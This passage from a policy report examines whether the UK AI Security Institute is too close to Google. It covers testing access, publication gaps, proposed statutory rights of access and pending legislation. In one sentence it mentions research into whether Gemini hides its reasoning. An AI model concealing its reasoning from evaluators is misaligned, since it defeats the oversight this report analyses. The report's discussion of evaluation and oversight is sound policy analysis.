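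He also said that AISI had evaluated "all the core frontier models" that the three companies had released recently, though he could not say whether it had evaluated the first generation. This is the broadest official claim about AISI's testing of Google's models in the first half of 2026, when Google's model cards did not mention the testing. He did not define "core", so the claim may not cover the Flash models.

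The need for expertise is a strong argument for close cooperation. Even with a legal right to access a model, a tester would waste much of its time if it didn't know how the developer had built the safeguards. The companies can explain which filters are running, provide versions without them and say which results look odd. AISI's record suggests that it makes good use of this help. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release and note that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, partly because of its success.

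AISI also works with Google's rivals. The government has MoUs with OpenAI and Anthropic, and AISI has announced research partnerships with Microsoft and ElevenLabs. These ties make AISI less likely to favour Google over another company, since the others would notice and could complain. But they do little to answer the worry that AISI is too close to the whole industry, because if AISI depends on every developer, it has the same reason to be polite to all of them.

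The AI Security Institute's findings are the best evidence that the arrangement is not too close. An institute that wanted to please the industry would be unlikely to report major gaps in every leading model, or to warn the prime minister about the limits of current safety techniques. These statements don't single out any company, but they strengthen the case for regulating all of them.

Narayan's argument about access weakened within two months. He had told MPs to judge any change by whether the country was already getting the outcome it wanted, and he described Britain's access as "very tenuous". In September AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1, and the White House asked two companies to hold back other models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that access returned after 17 days. AISI's skill did not prevent the interruption, though it may have helped to restore access.

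### What favourable treatment would look like

An industry has "captured" a public body when the body serves the industry's interests instead of the public's. If this happened at AISI, it would probably show in small decisions about wording and timing.

| Possible sign | How an outsider might notice | Public evidence on Google |
|---|---|---|
| Softened findings | AISI calls a weakness minor, then other testers show that it is serious | AISI seems to have published no report on a named Gemini model, so nobody can compare |
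| Delayed publication | AISI reports on rivals within days but on Gemini after months | It published findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the announcement, but apparently none on Argon in the first two months |
| Favourable treatment | Google gets easier tests, longer for repairs or more say over the text | None of the critics cites a case, but AISI publishes too little about its tests to rule one out |

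AISI has published reports on named models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but apparently never on one from Google. This difference deserves the most attention because it is what people would see if AISI had agreed to protect its research partner.

The dates are evidence against that explanation. AISI published reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, a year before the research MoU, and it seems to have published nothing similar on Gemini in that period either. The partnership cannot have caused a difference that already existed. Mythos was also an unusual case, because Anthropic had withheld it from the public for fear that it could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world, and security experts badly wanted an outside opinion.

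It seems more likely that Google gave access too late for a report at launch, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro, or did not agree to one. If Google did refuse, the public would learn less about Gemini than about Claude even if AISI's staff were perfectly impartial. The problem would be that a company can decide whether its own test results are published, and moving staff or banning joint research would not fix that.

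### Proposed remedies

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants independent evaluators to have a legal right of access. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the committee recommends requiring developers of designated high-risk systems to give evaluators "meaningful access" and to support their own safety claims with evidence. A material change in a model's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. Google could then no longer be the only one deciding whether a model such as Gemini 3.6 Flash was different enough from its predecessor to need full testing.

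In the earlier example, a legal right makes AISI less likely to lose its access if it publishes, which removes most of its reason to stay silent. Leaving enforcement to a separate regulator, as the committee proposes, should also help AISI keep having frank conversations with engineers. But the engineers may become more careful if they know that the regulator can ask AISI for its notes.

This is the main drawback of a law, and Narayan was right to take it seriously. Companies now voluntarily give AISI some help that would be hard to describe in a statute. Parliament could reduce the problem by requiring only a minimum, such as access to the final version of each major model, with its filters both on and off, several weeks before release, and leaving anything further voluntary. The law would still have limited reach, because companies based in the United States and China develop most of the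 leading models. Britain could bar a model from its own market, but it could not force the US government to allow a test.

Rules on publication would address a different problem and might not need a law. In 2024, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called for the government to name developers that do not submit their models for testing. AISI could go further and publish a short notice within, say, 30 days of each major release. The notice would state when AISI received the model, which version it received, what level of access it had and whether it had told the company about any serious weakness. The company could correct errors and ask AISI to remove dangerous details, but could not block the notice. A company might respond by giving AISI fewer models, so publication rules would work better alongside a right of access.

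AISI could also separate the staff who test Gemini from those who do research with Google. People could then check whether the two have the "separate kind of relationship" Isaac described. A full separation would be difficult for an institute with about 100 technical staff, because the best people to test whether Gemini hides its reasoning may be those who study that problem with Google. AISI could let them advise on methods while other staff ran the test and wrote the verdict. It could apply the same rule to people who had recently left Google or were negotiating a job there.

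Having more testers would also make any one relationship less important. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help build a British industry of companies that evaluate AI. AISI would help set the requirements, and the UK Accreditation Service would certify the companies that met them. They propose this mainly for economic growth and to give AISI a role beyond testing before release, but a second tester could also catch what AISI misses or plays down. However, if Google chooses and pays the private testers, they have more reason to please it than AISI does.

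### Where legislation stands

The Labour government once planned to change AISI's status by law. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told technology executives soon after he took office in 2024 that an AI bill would focus on large language models. According to eWeek, the bill would also have made the institute an arm's-length body. That would have made AISI somewhat more independent of the ministers who try to attract investment from the companies it tests. The government then delayed its plans.

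In July 2025 a parliamentarian asked whether AISI would get statutory powers. Feryal Clark answered for the government that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Baroness Lloyd gave the same answer in October when asked in the Lords about binding regulatory functions for AISI (Parallel Parliament). Under this approach, a medical regulator would check an AI tool that a hospital wants to use. The approach works much less well for a general model that someone could use at home to plan a cyber-attack, because no regulator is responsible for that use before it happens.

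Narayan went a little further in 2026. He told MPs in July that he was "not at all ruling out" a statutory footing for AISI's access, and said in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo, who leads the Ada Lovelace Institute's work on UK public policy, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that his October plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

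The bill closest to becoming law is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in the House of Lords in October. It would require providers of essential services, such as health, energy and water, to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Narayan announced amendments on reporting and reviewing serious AI incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Polo noted that the reporting duty might apply only to organisations that suffer an incident, not to AI companies. Neither the bill nor the amendments, as ministers have described them, would give AISI a right to test a model.

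Burnham's statement at the end of November included more money for testing but no bill on access to models. One of the four principles he wants other countries to accept is that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. In the UK, he only offered companies AISI's help with such checks. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, so even if ministers agreed at once, AISI would still need Google's permission to test the next few Gemini models.
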